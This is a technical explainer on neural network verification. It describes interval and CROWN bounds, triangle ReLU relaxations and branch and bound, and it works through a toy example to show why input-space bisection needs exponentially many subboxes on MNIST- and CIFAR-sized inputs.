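# Why input-space bisection breaks down on high-dimensional image inputs

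## Verifying an image classifier by splitting the problem

Neural network verification means proving that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this because a region of images contains far more images than anyone can run through the network, and researchers have repeatedly found changes too small for a person to notice that change a classifier's answer. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a required property, and tries either to prove the property for the whole region or to find an input that violates it.

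Most verifiers start with a fast, conservative calculation. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem in two and try again on each part. The most obvious split halves the range of one input. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs but fails on most image problems, where hundreds or thousands of pixels vary at once.

### Networks, margins and robustness queries

Each neuron in a hidden layer of a feedforward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, z. We call z the neuron's input. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network inputs of an image classifier are the image's pixel values. We write d for the number of network inputs and n for the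 number of ReLU neurons.

The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the classification is correct if all nine are positive. Verifiers usually append the subtraction to the network as one more layer. LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that this layer is linear, so bounding it adds no error of its own.

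The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Despite its name, the ball is a box, because the limit on each pixel is independent of the others and all pixels can change by the full ε at once. Verifying robustness means determining whether the margin is positive on the entire ball, or equivalently, whether its minimum there is positive. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) use this standard form for every property they treat in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

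Three sizes of input matter in what follows.

- **5 inputs.** The ACAS Xu networks are prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made them a standard test for verifiers: 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The inputs, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, list, are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. A typical property is that the network reports no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away.
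- **784 inputs.** MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels.
- **3,072 inputs.** CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists the same three numbers among the benchmarks for the field's annual contest, in a column headed "effective input dimension". The word "effective" matters because a query's free parameters, the quantities that vary independently in it, can be far fewer than the pixels. In an ordinary L-infinity query on an image, the two counts are equal.

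### Bounding the margin

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to find the exact minimum of the margin quickly in every case. Verifiers instead compute a lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive, the true minimum is also positive and the property holds. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose. The relaxation gap is the difference between the true minimum on a region and the computed lower bound.

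The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input z over the region. Interval arithmetic does this with little computation. For l, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value its source can take and each negative weight by the highest, then adds the products. For u, it swaps the lowest and highest values. Applying ReLU to l and u gives the range of the neuron's output, and the verifier uses these ranges to bound the next layer.

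For the first hidden layer the result is exact, since every pixel can reach its worst value independently of the others. In deeper layers it is usually loose, because interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range but ignores that neurons share inputs. For example, a toy network from Bunel and colleagues has two inputs between −2 and 2 and the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU's input lies between −4 and 4, so its output lies between 0 and 4, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8 for y. But y could reach −8 only if x₁ + x₂ were 4 and −4 at once, and its true minimum is −4.

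A better method keeps part of that relation. If l is at least zero, the neuron passes its input through unchanged on the whole region; if u is at most zero, it outputs zero throughout. Either way it behaves linearly and the verifier can treat it exactly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and only unstable neurons need a relaxation, meaning a simpler set of constraints that contains the neuron's true behaviour along with some behaviour it does not have. The usual choice, which Bunel and colleagues take from Ehlers's verifier Planet, consists of three linear constraints on the output a:

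a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Drawn in a plane with z across and a upwards, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along the two lower sides. The upper side is a straight line joining the endpoints of its graph, and the relaxation allows everything in between. Left of zero the vertical distance between that line and the true function is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. Right of zero it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks. The largest vertical gap therefore sits at z = 0 and equals

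−lu/(u − l).

This gap is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1. A neuron that is only just unstable has a much smaller gap, about 0.09 when l = −0.1 and u = 1.

Replacing every unstable neuron with its triangle turns minimising the margin into a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. On the toy network, the constraints cap the two outputs at (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. These caps always add up to 4, so y cannot fall below −4. This proves y > −5, the property in Bunel and colleagues' example, without any splitting.

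Linear programs become slow on large networks, so current tools mostly use a faster method called CROWN. It keeps the upper side of each triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single line through the origin, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier then works backwards from the margin, substituting one layer at a time, until it has a lower bound that is a linear function of the pixels, A·x + c. The minimum of this function over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is A·x₀ + c − ε Σ|Aᵢ|, a closed form that *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses throughout. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the bound. LeCates and Wu's tool Luna follows the common order. It runs an interval pass to find which neurons are unstable, then CROWN passes to tighten their l and u, then a final pass for the margin.

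The quality of all this depends on the bounds l and u, which are slow to update. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing the bounds in full can take 10 seconds for a single part of the problem. A verifier that has to examine many thousands of parts must therefore save time somewhere.

### Branch and bound

When the bound on the whole region is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several verifiers with quite different origins were all running the same loop, known in optimisation as branch and bound. For a yes-or-no question it goes like this:

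1. Put the original region on a list of open parts.
2. Take one part off the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over it. If the bound is positive, the property holds on that part, and the part needs no further work.
3. If the bound is not positive, run the network on one or more actual images from the part. A margin of zero or less on any of them is a counterexample, and the verifier stops and reports that the property is false.
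4. If no counterexample turns up, split the part in two and put both halves on the list.
5. Return to step 2. Once the list is empty, the property holds on the whole original region.

Implementations differ. Bunel and colleagues always take the part with the lowest bound next, and try both random images and the point where the relaxed problem reached its minimum. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, normally searches for a counterexample and tries a single bounding pass before it enters the loop. It can then bound tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

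Each split replaces one part with two, so after m splits there are m + 1 parts, counting those already finished. The split depth of a part is the number of successive splits between it and the original region. The loop can end early if it finds an image that violates the property, but proving a true property requires a positive bound on every part.

Step 4 leaves open how to split, and there are two main ways.

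Input bisection cuts a box into two smaller boxes, called subboxes, by halving the range of one input. The verifier can run the same bounding code on them with only two numbers changed. The simplest rule for choosing the input takes the one with the widest range. Li and colleagues describe a better rule, which takes the input with the largest product of range and coefficient |Aᵢ| in the linear bound, on the reasoning that this input contributes most to the bound's looseness. Bunel and colleagues compute a fast bound for every possible cut, which takes at least d times as much computation as one bound.

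Activation splitting divides a problem into two cases, according to whether the input to one ReLU neuron is negative or non-negative. The neuron outputs zero in the first case and its input unchanged in the second, so neither case needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron. The pixels keep their full ranges, but each case adds a constraint on them. If the neuron is in the first hidden layer, this constraint cuts the input box along a flat surface that can run at any angle, whereas input bisection can only cut parallel to the box's sides.

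PyRAT's developers told Ladner and colleagues that the tool, which placed third in the 2026 competition, can split on inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits on ReLU neurons for larger networks.

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Completeness is the stronger demand. In the definition of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a complete verifier never answers "unknown", and reports a violation only where there is one. A single bounding pass is sound but incomplete, because it has to give up whenever the bound is too loose. Splitting repairs this. With activation splitting, at most 2ⁿ parts fix every neuron, and on each of them the margin is linear and a linear program finds its minimum exactly. With input bisection there is no such final list, but the relaxation gap shrinks towards zero along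 with the subboxes, so a property whose true minimum is above zero gets its proof after finitely many cuts. (If the minimum is exactly zero, bisection may run forever.)

Completeness in this sense assumes unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Tools compute in floating point, and LeCates and Wu acknowledge that the guarantees of Luna and other leading verifiers hold only up to rounding error. Time is the more serious limit. The competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, allows 5.6 hours for 200 queries, or about 100 seconds each, and a query that runs out of time scores nothing. Both kinds of splitting eventually reach an answer, but in practice they differ in how many parts they need first.

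### A running example

A very small network makes the counting concrete. Let the inputs x₁, …, x_d each lie between −1 and 1, which is an L-infinity ball of radius 1 around an all-zero image, and let s be their mean. Two separate neurons both compute ReLU(s), each with weight 1/d on every input. The margin adds the first and subtracts the second:

margin = 0.4 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s).

The two terms cancel, so the margin is 0.4 for every image in the box. The true minimum is 0.4 and the property holds.

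A verifier that bounds each neuron separately cannot see this. The mean of numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −1 and 1, so l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, and both are unstable. Interval arithmetic lets the first output be 0 while the second is 1, and returns −0.6. The triangle relaxation does better. It holds the first output at or above max(s, 0) and the second at or below (s + 1)/2, so the lowest margin it allows at a given s is

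0.4 + max(s, 0) − (s + 1)/2.

This equals 0.4 at s = −1 and s = 1, and falls linearly from each end to −0.1 at s = 0. There the relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0 and the second 0.5, although both receive the same input. The relaxation gap is 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5, and all of it comes from the triangle of the subtracted neuron. CROWN does no better, because with slope α on the first neuron its bound is −0.1 − |α − 0.5|, which is at best −0.1. Neither bound proves the property, and no image is a counterexample, so the verifier must split.

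The example is contrived so that a reader can check every later number by hand. The cancellation is obvious to a person, and a verifier that constrained the two neurons jointly would also account for it. TwinStream, an earlier set of synthetic test problems from Bunel and colleagues, has a similar design, in which two identical copies of a random network are subtracted from each other and a positive constant is added. Halving one input's range barely changes the bound when d is large, while a single split on the subtracted neuron closes the gap. The unsplit bound is −0.1 at every size, whether there are 5, 784 or 3,072 inputs, so any effect of dimension in this example must come from the splitting.

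## What halving one pixel's range does to the output bound

According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), splitting by input dimension is intractable for image classification because the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. So many subproblems are needed because each cut tightens the output bound very little, and the effect of a single cut is easy to calculate exactly.

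### One half keeps the worst corner

Suppose the verifier has bounded the margin from below by a linear function A·x + c of the pixels. Over a box, this function is lowest at a corner where every pixel with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and every pixel with a negative coefficient is at the top. Halving the range of pixel i cuts the box in two, and the function has the same minimum on the half containing that corner as it had on the whole box.

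For example, the function 3x₁ − 2x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a minimum of −5 at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. If the verifier halves the range of x₁, the minimum is still −5 on the half from −1 to 0 and rises to −2 on the other half. If it halves the range of x₂ instead, the minimum is still −5 on the half from 0 to 1 and rises to −3 on the other half.

Halving pixel i's range raises the lower bound on one half by ε|Aᵢ| and leaves the bound on the other half unchanged. The proof needs a positive lower bound on both halves, so the split doesn't help with the harder one. Even the improvement on the easier half is small for an image, because d is large. If all d coefficients have the same size, ε|Aᵢ| is only 1/(2d) of the distance between the function's lowest and highest values on the box.

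The same thing happens with linear programs. If the verifier keeps its old triangle relaxations after the split, the relaxed problem still reaches its minimum at some image in one of the two halves, so the bound for that half does not improve.

Any gain on the worse half must therefore come from a tighter relaxation of the unstable neurons. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that the error comes from the relaxed ReLUs, so a good cut tightens them. A smaller box can narrow the interval from l to u at a neuron, which makes the triangle used to relax its ReLU smaller.

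Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* that, for a network with one hidden layer, splitting the input range and recomputing the triangle relaxation on each part never makes the linear-programming bound worse. However, a badly chosen split can leave the bound unchanged, as Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in their longer paper, *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*.

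Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around the point where a network's output was lowest and compared two lower bounds, one from the original triangles with only the input ranges updated and one from triangles rebuilt for each box. The rebuilt triangles gave clearly tighter bounds, and the difference was larger on a deep ACAS network than on a shallow one.

### How much a first-layer neuron tightens

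A first-layer neuron computes z = w·x + b. Over an L-infinity ball of radius ε, each pixel can move z by up to ε|wᵢ| in either direction, so z ranges over an interval of width 2ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Pixel i accounts for 2ε|wᵢ| of that width. Halving its range removes half of its contribution, which as a fraction of the whole is

|wᵢ| / (2‖w‖₁).

If all d weights have the same size, halving one input's range narrows the output bound by 1/(2d) of its width. That is 10% for 5 inputs, 0.064% for 784 and 0.016% for 3,072.

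Only one end of the interval moves in each half. If wᵢ is positive, restricting the pixel to the lower half of its range lowers u by ε|wᵢ|, and restricting it to the upper half raises l by the same amount.

In the running example every weight is 1/d and ε is 1, so in one half u falls from 1 to 1 − 1/d while l stays at −1. Putting these into the formula for the triangle's largest gap, −lu/(u − l), gives (d − 1)/(2d − 1). The other half is a mirror image and gives the same value. All of the relaxation gap in this example comes from that one triangle, so the formula gives the new relaxation gap directly:

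| Inputs | Share of the neuron's interval removed | Relaxation gap after one cut (0.5 before) | Bound on the margin (−0.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.4444 | −0.0444 |
| 784 | 0.064% | 0.4997 | −0.0997 |
| 3,072 | 0.016% | 0.4999 | −0.0999 |

To prove the property, the verifier has to bring the gap below 0.4, a reduction of 0.1. With 5 inputs, the first cut achieves more than half of that reduction. With 784 inputs it achieves about 0.3%, and with 3,072 about 0.08%.

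The example also shows that the gain depends entirely on redrawing the triangle relaxation. With CROWN's best slope, α = 0.5, the pixel coefficients cancel, so the lower bound is the constant −0.1. A verifier that halved a pixel's range but kept the old relaxation would get −0.1 on both halves, regardless of the number of inputs.

The two halves give equal results here because zero lies in the middle of the neuron's interval. When it does not, one half gets most of the improvement. For example, if l = −0.1 and u = 1, raising l by a small amount δ shrinks the triangle's gap by about 0.83δ, whereas lowering u by δ shrinks it by less than 0.01δ. For the balanced neuron, both figures are 0.25δ. The half in which u moves therefore barely tightens this neuron's relaxation.

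A cut can also make a neuron stable, which removes its triangle. Li and colleagues give this as one reason why splitting the input domain helps. It requires l or u to be within ε|wᵢ| of zero already. A single bisection can make a first-layer neuron stable in both halves only if the neuron depends on just one pixel. This is because l would have to rise to zero or above in one half and u fall to zero or below in the other, which requires u − l ≤ 2ε|wᵢ|. Since u − l = 2ε‖w‖₁, every weight other than wᵢ would have to be zero. Splitting on the neuron itself, by contrast, always makes it stable on both sides.

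### Uneven weights and convolutions

Weights in real networks are unequal, and halving a pixel's range narrows a neuron's interval more when the pixel has a larger absolute weight. If 10 of 784 pixels carry half of a neuron's total absolute weight in equal shares, halving the range of one of them narrows the interval by 2.5%, about 39 times the reduction with equal weights.

There is a limit to how much this can help. The values |wᵢ|/(2‖w‖₁) sum to one half over all pixels, however uneven the weights, so their average is exactly 1/(2d) for every first-layer neuron. Different neurons can also have different heavy pixels, so a cut that helps one may do nothing for another. To match the 10% of the five-input case, one pixel would have to carry a fifth of the absolute weight at every neuron that matters for the bound.

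Convolutional layers are the most important departure from equal weights, because each neuron reads only a small patch of the image. The larger of the two MNIST networks that Bunel and colleagues verified starts with a layer of 16 channels, each sliding a 4×4 kernel over the image in steps of two pixels. With one pixel of padding around the edge, each channel has 14 × 14 positions, so the layer has 3,136 neurons. A neuron away from the edge has only 16 inputs. If those inputs have equal weights, halving the range of one removes 1/32 of the neuron's interval, or about 3%.

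That is nearly 50 times better than 0.064%, but it applies to very few neurons. An interior pixel falls under two kernel positions in each direction, four in all, so with 16 channels it affects 64 of the layer's 3,136 neurons. The other 98% do not change. Averaged over the whole layer, the reduction is 64/3,136 × 1/32 = 1/1,568, which is again exactly 1/(2d) for d = 784.

Whether the average is the right measure depends on how the neurons contribute to the bound. For one hidden layer, Anderson and colleagues bounded the relaxation error by a sum over neurons, assuming that the relaxed and true problems reach their optimum at the same input. Each term is the triangle's largest gap multiplied by the neuron's weight in the output. They also showed that if the intervals of all neurons shrink towards zero by a common factor, the sum shrinks by that factor. Cutting one pixel's range under a convolution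 has a much weaker effect, because it reduces only about 2% of the terms, by a few per cent each. The sum barely changes if the error is spread evenly over the layer, but it can fall considerably more if most of the error comes from a handful of neurons that all read the patch containing that pixel.

### What reaches the later layers

The narrower first-layer intervals help later layers only if the verifier recomputes the later layers' bounds too. With interval arithmetic, the width of a second-layer neuron's interval is a weighted sum of the widths of the first-layer outputs. When the pixel's range is halved, the fraction by which the neuron's interval narrows is therefore a weighted average of the fractions by which those outputs narrow, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

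ReLU discards part of the gain. An unstable neuron's output ranges from 0 to u, so under interval arithmetic, a cut that raises l but leaves the neuron unstable doesn't change the output range. When a cut lowers u, the full reduction carries through. CROWN and linear programs do better because a higher l lowers the upper side of the triangle, which they use to bound the next layer.

In the convolutional network above, the 3% reduction soon shrinks in later layers. The figures below assume equal weights, balanced neurons with equal output ranges, and a pixel well away from the edge, and they are averaged over the two halves. The second convolutional layer again uses 4×4 kernels with a step of two, so each of its neurons reads 16 positions of the first layer. At most four of those positions read the halved pixel, so the reduction is at most 4/16 of 1/32, or 0.8%. Each neuron in the next layer,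 which is fully connected, reads all 49 positions of the second layer. The pixel does not reach most of those positions, and the reduction falls to 1/1,568. The advantage of the small kernels is therefore gone by the layers that compute the class scores.

This calculation uses the crudest bounds, and a trained network won't satisfy its assumptions exactly. Rubies-Royo and colleagues derived the corresponding effect for linear-programming bounds. They used the linear program's shadow prices, which are the rates at which its optimum changes when a constraint moves, to calculate how fast l and u change at each neuron when one face of the input box moves inwards. For the first layer, the solver gives these rates directly. In deeper layers, moving the face also changes the triangles of all the earlier layers, so each neuron's rate depends on the rates of every layer before it.

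### The cost of choosing a pixel

Halving the range of most pixels barely improves the output bound, so it is useful to find the few that improve it more. The most direct way is to try every input, as Bunel and colleagues do in one of their methods. For each cut, they compute a bound on each half and keep the lower of the two, then split the input for which this number is highest. The rule is sensible because it scores a cut by its worse half. It takes two bound computations per input, or 2d per split for d inputs, which is 10 for an ACAS network, 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The trials can't reuse the old neuron intervals, because the worse half of every cut would then give the unsplit bound and all pixels would tie.

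On small problems, scoring the inputs saves much more computation than it uses. In a test on 20 ACAS properties, it reduced the number of parts to examine by about a factor of ten compared with always halving the widest range. The average time per part was 1.81 seconds with scoring and 2.11 seconds without, so the ten trial bounds added no noticeable time to that of the linear programs. But the authors say that the computation needed for scoring grows with the number of inputs, and that this limitation makes such methods infeasible when the input dimension is high.

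A graphics processor reduces the problem but does not remove it. At the batch sizes Li and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, all 6,144 trials for a CIFAR-10 image would fit in one batch. But a batch of 20,000 would be enough to choose the next cut for only three parts, while the same batch could bound 20,000 parts.

Some scores avoid the 2d computations. ReluVal, the verifier introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, bounds the gradient of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass, then cuts the input with the largest product of gradient bound and range. The score that Li and colleagues recommend, |Aᵢ| times the range, takes even less computation because the verifier already has the coefficients from an earlier bounding pass. By the corner argument, though, the bound on the better half improves by half of this score if the relaxation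 stays the same. The score does not directly measure the change on the worse half, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't always improve on cutting the widest range. In the running example, their score is zero for every pixel.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues object to gradient scores on similar grounds. They argue that the gradient bound may be very loose, or that the network may attain it only in a tiny part of the box. Their own score uses the shadow prices to estimate l and u at every neuron after each possible cut, and picks the cut that leaves the unstable neurons with the smallest total of −l·u. It took less computing time than gradient scores on eight of the ten standard ACAS properties. On one property the number of parts fell from 464 to 164, while on another it rose from 95 to 245. These networks have only five inputs, so a cut tightens the output bound by 10% on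 average. They did not test the method on images.

ReluVal's gradient bounds have a second use, which can help far more than a single bisection. If the gradient with respect to some input has the same sign throughout the box, the output is monotonic in that input, and its extremes lie at the two ends of the input's range. The verifier can then check only the end values instead of bisecting the range. The bounds must be tight enough to establish the sign, however. In the running example, the true gradient is zero for every pixel, but because both neurons are unstable, the computed bounds run from −1/d to 1/d, and ReluVal's test would not apply to any of them.

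## How split depth and the number of subboxes grow with input dimension

Halving one pixel's range barely tightens the output bound, so a proof for an image needs many successive splits, and each further level of splitting can double the number of subboxes. The total depends on how much the pixel ranges must be narrowed and how many pixels must be split.

### The uniform grid

The simplest strategy to analyse cuts every input's range into N equal pieces. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gives a convergence guarantee for it. For any box X, the verifier ReluVal computes an interval F(X) that contains every output the network produces on X. The guarantee uses two quantities:

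- **w(X)** is the width of the box, normally taken to be the length of its widest side. For an output interval, w is simply its length.
- **L** is a Lipschitz constant, a number for which w(F(X)) ≤ L·w(X) on the original box and on every box inside it. For a single first-layer neuron, the sum of the absolute weights will do. A smaller L means faster convergence.

The excess width is the width of the computed output range minus that of the true one. After the grid cut, the theorem limits it to

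2L·w(X)/N.

Each subbox has width w(X)/N, so its output interval is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That interval contains at least one output the network produces, so it extends past the true range by at most its own width. This can happen at both ends of the range, which gives the factor of 2. Verification needs only the lower end, so the computed lower bound on the margin is within L·w(X)/N of the true minimum.

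Splitting each of the d inputs into N pieces improves the guarantee in proportion to N, but it produces N^d subboxes, because any piece of the first input can occur with any piece of the second, and so on.

The formula printed in the paper takes a union over only N of the N^d subboxes. The first box combines the first piece of every input, the second combines the second piece of every input, and so on along the diagonal. With two or more inputs, these boxes leave at least half of the region uncovered. For example, the function x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. With N = 2, each of the two diagonal boxes gives −0.5 to 0.5, so their union misses half of the true range. The bound 2L·w(X)/N is correct for the union over all N^d subboxes. The error in the formula does not affect ReluVal, because the tool keeps both halves of every box it cuts.

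With a single input, N pieces cover the whole input range. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) proves convergence for that case in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Even the coarsest grid, N = 2, has too many subboxes to process for images. It has 32 subboxes for 5 inputs, about 10^236 for 784 and about 6 × 10^924 for 3,072. Each subbox lies at split depth d, since reaching it takes one cut per input. *A Piecewise Convexification Method for Non-Convex Multi-Objective Optimization Programs with Box Constraints* (2022) shows more generally that t rounds of halving the longest edge of every box produce 2^t boxes. On an L-infinity ball, where all sides start equal, the first d rounds halve each side once, which only halves the guaranteed error.

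In the running example, N does not depend on the input dimension. Interval arithmetic has L = 2 because the margin subtracts one neuron from another and each neuron's output range is at most as wide as the box. With w(X) = 2, the lower bound is within 4/N of the true minimum of 0.4, so N = 11 is enough to prove the property for any number of inputs. But splitting each input into 11 pieces gives 161,051 subboxes for 5 inputs and about 10^816 for 784 inputs.

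### What a fixed number of subboxes buys

A real verifier needs far fewer subboxes than the grid because it splits only those on which its bound is still inconclusive. *Power and beauty of interval methods*, an overview of interval algorithms for optimisation, treats this selectivity as essential because halving a box in each of n directions leaves up to 2ⁿ subboxes to test, so an algorithm has to discard the unpromising ones as early as possible.

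ReluVal's tree of bisections on ACAS Xu problems was often lopsided, so a few processor threads kept refining difficult regions while most of the others stood idle. Bisecting the most influential input first, instead of taking the inputs in sequence, reduced the average depth by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%. One would expect a modest reduction in depth to shorten the running time considerably, since each level can double the work.

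Volume limits how much adaptive splitting can help. Each cut halves a box's volume, so a subbox at split depth k has 2^(−k) of the original volume. The finished subboxes must together fill the original box. If the verifier cannot finish any subbox before depth k, it needs at least 2^k of them, however it chooses its cuts.

The remaining question is how much a given depth achieves. With equal weights, halving one pixel's range narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by 1/(2d) of its width, so halving k different pixels narrows it by

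k/(2d).

Cutting the same pixel again is less useful, since the second cut removes only a quarter of its original range and the third an eighth. By the same formula, narrowing the interval by a fraction φ takes a depth of at least 2dφ. The required depth grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the number of subboxes grows exponentially with the depth.

Suppose the verifier can afford about a million subboxes and cuts evenly, which takes it to depth 20 (2^20 = 1,048,576):

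| Inputs | Cuts leading to each subbox | Inputs with their full range | Neuron's interval narrowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 per input | 0 | 93.8% |
| 784 | 1 each for 20 inputs | 764 | 1.3% |
| 3,072 | 1 each for 20 inputs | 3,052 | 0.3% |

With 5 inputs, each side and the neuron's interval shrink to a sixteenth of their original length. In all three rows, a subbox has less than a millionth of the original volume. But volume is the product of the side lengths, while the width of the neuron's interval depends on their weighted sum, so halving 20 of 784 sides divides the volume by about a million and leaves the interval almost unchanged.

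More computing power hardly helps. Increasing the number of subboxes a thousandfold, to about a billion, adds ten levels and brings the total narrowing of the MNIST interval to 1.9%. Narrowing the interval by 10%, which takes a single cut with 5 inputs, takes 157 levels for MNIST and 615 for CIFAR-10. If no subbox can close earlier, this requires at least 2 × 10^47 subboxes for MNIST and 10^185 for CIFAR-10.

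Convolutional layers have the same problem. In the MNIST network described earlier, where each neuron reads a 4×4 patch, 16 cuts halve the intervals of all the neurons that read one particular patch. That could take 65,536 subboxes, and it covers only one of 196 positions. A second patch that shares no pixels with the first needs 16 more cuts inside each of those subboxes, which raises the split depth to 32 and could multiply the number of subboxes by another 65,536.

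The developers of PyRAT and ReluVal both found that bisection scales poorly with input dimension. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) explains that the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of inputs because the inputs are "often very interconnected" and the tool has to split several of them to gain precision. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports that the efficiency of bisection "decreases drastically" as the number of input dimensions grows, and gives this as a reason for building a successor to ReluVal that splits on neurons.

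### Measured counts with few inputs

Bisection can reach a considerable depth when few inputs vary. In one ReluVal experiment on an ACAS Xu network, the distance to the other aircraft ranged from 400 to 10,000 while both angles and both speeds stayed fixed. The question was where the network correctly advises a strong right turn. ReluVal divided the range into 262,144 intervals, which is 2^18, and proved 163,915 of them safe. It located the boundary at a distance of 6,402.36, with no violations below it. (The counts in the results table add up to 262,145, one too many.)

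This number reflects the precision the researchers asked for more than the difficulty of the property. They set ReluVal to keep splitting until the intervals were shorter than a set limit, so that it could separate safe distances from unsafe ones. With one input, 18 levels of splitting reduce each interval to 1/262,144 of the original range. Spread over 784 equally weighted pixels, the same 18 levels leave 766 pixels unsplit and narrow a neuron's interval by 1.1%.

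Lemesle and colleagues report results for a network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms. It has 7 inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons. The four properties they checked let several inputs vary widely, which leaves 60% to 100% of the neurons unstable. PyRAT proved all four by input bisection, using between 879 and 10,113 bounding passes per property. If every cut makes two parts, 10,113 passes correspond to 5,057 finished subboxes, fewer than the 16,384 that halving every input twice would produce.

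These figures are for zonotopes, a relaxation that represents each neuron as a linear function of shared noise terms. PyRAT can tighten it with the two lower sides of the triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Adding them reduced the passes for the hardest property from 10,113 to 2,967, so the number of subboxes depends on the relaxation as well as the inputs. But each pass took about 0.03 seconds instead of 0.006, and the total time for the four properties rose from 95 to 140 seconds. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) states that the number of subproblems is often a good approximation of total time, which is reasonable as long as the bounding method stays the same.

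### Counting subboxes in the running example

The running example is 0.4 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), where s is the mean of the d inputs. Its subboxes can be counted exactly for d = 5, and their number has rigorous bounds for the larger sizes. The verifier closes a subbox when it proves that the margin is positive everywhere on it.

The two neurons share the same bounds, which start at l = −1 and u = 1. The first cut of any pixel moves one bound inwards by 1/d. Later cuts of the same pixel move the bounds less, so after k cuts l and u have moved by at most k/d in total.

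The lower bound on the margin is 0.4 minus the triangle's largest gap, so a subbox with unstable neurons closes when

−lu/(u − l) < 0.4.

For a given total movement, the denominator u − l is fixed, and the gap is smallest when the product −lu is smallest. This happens when all the movement is at one end. Suppose l stays at −1. The gap is then u/(1 + u), which falls below 0.4 once u is less than 2/3. The bounds must therefore move by more than 1/3 in total, which requires

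k > d/3.

A subbox could also close if the neurons became stable, but that requires l or u to move by at least 1, which takes at least d cuts. So no subbox closes at depth d/3 or less, whichever pixels the verifier chooses.

With 5 inputs, this allows subboxes to close from depth 2. Two cuts of different inputs produce four subboxes. In two of them, both cuts have moved the same bound, for example to l = −1 and u = 0.6. The gap is then 0.375 and the margin's lower bound is 0.025, so the subbox closes. In the other two, l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, so the gap is 0.4, the lower bound is zero and the result is inconclusive. Cutting each of these once more brings one of the bounds to 0.6 in size, which reduces the gap to 0.343 and closes all four new subboxes. The proof needs six subboxes, two at depth 2 and four at depth 3. The grid calculation needed 161,051 because it used a looser relaxation, a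 worst-case guarantee and the same fineness everywhere.

With 784 inputs, no subbox closes before depth 262, so the proof needs at least 2^262 subboxes, or about 7 × 10^78. At that depth, at least 522 pixels in each subbox still have their full range. A verifier that bounded a billion subboxes per second would take about 2 × 10^62 years. With 3,072 inputs, no subbox closes before depth 1,025, so the proof needs at least 2^1025 subboxes, or about 4 × 10^308.

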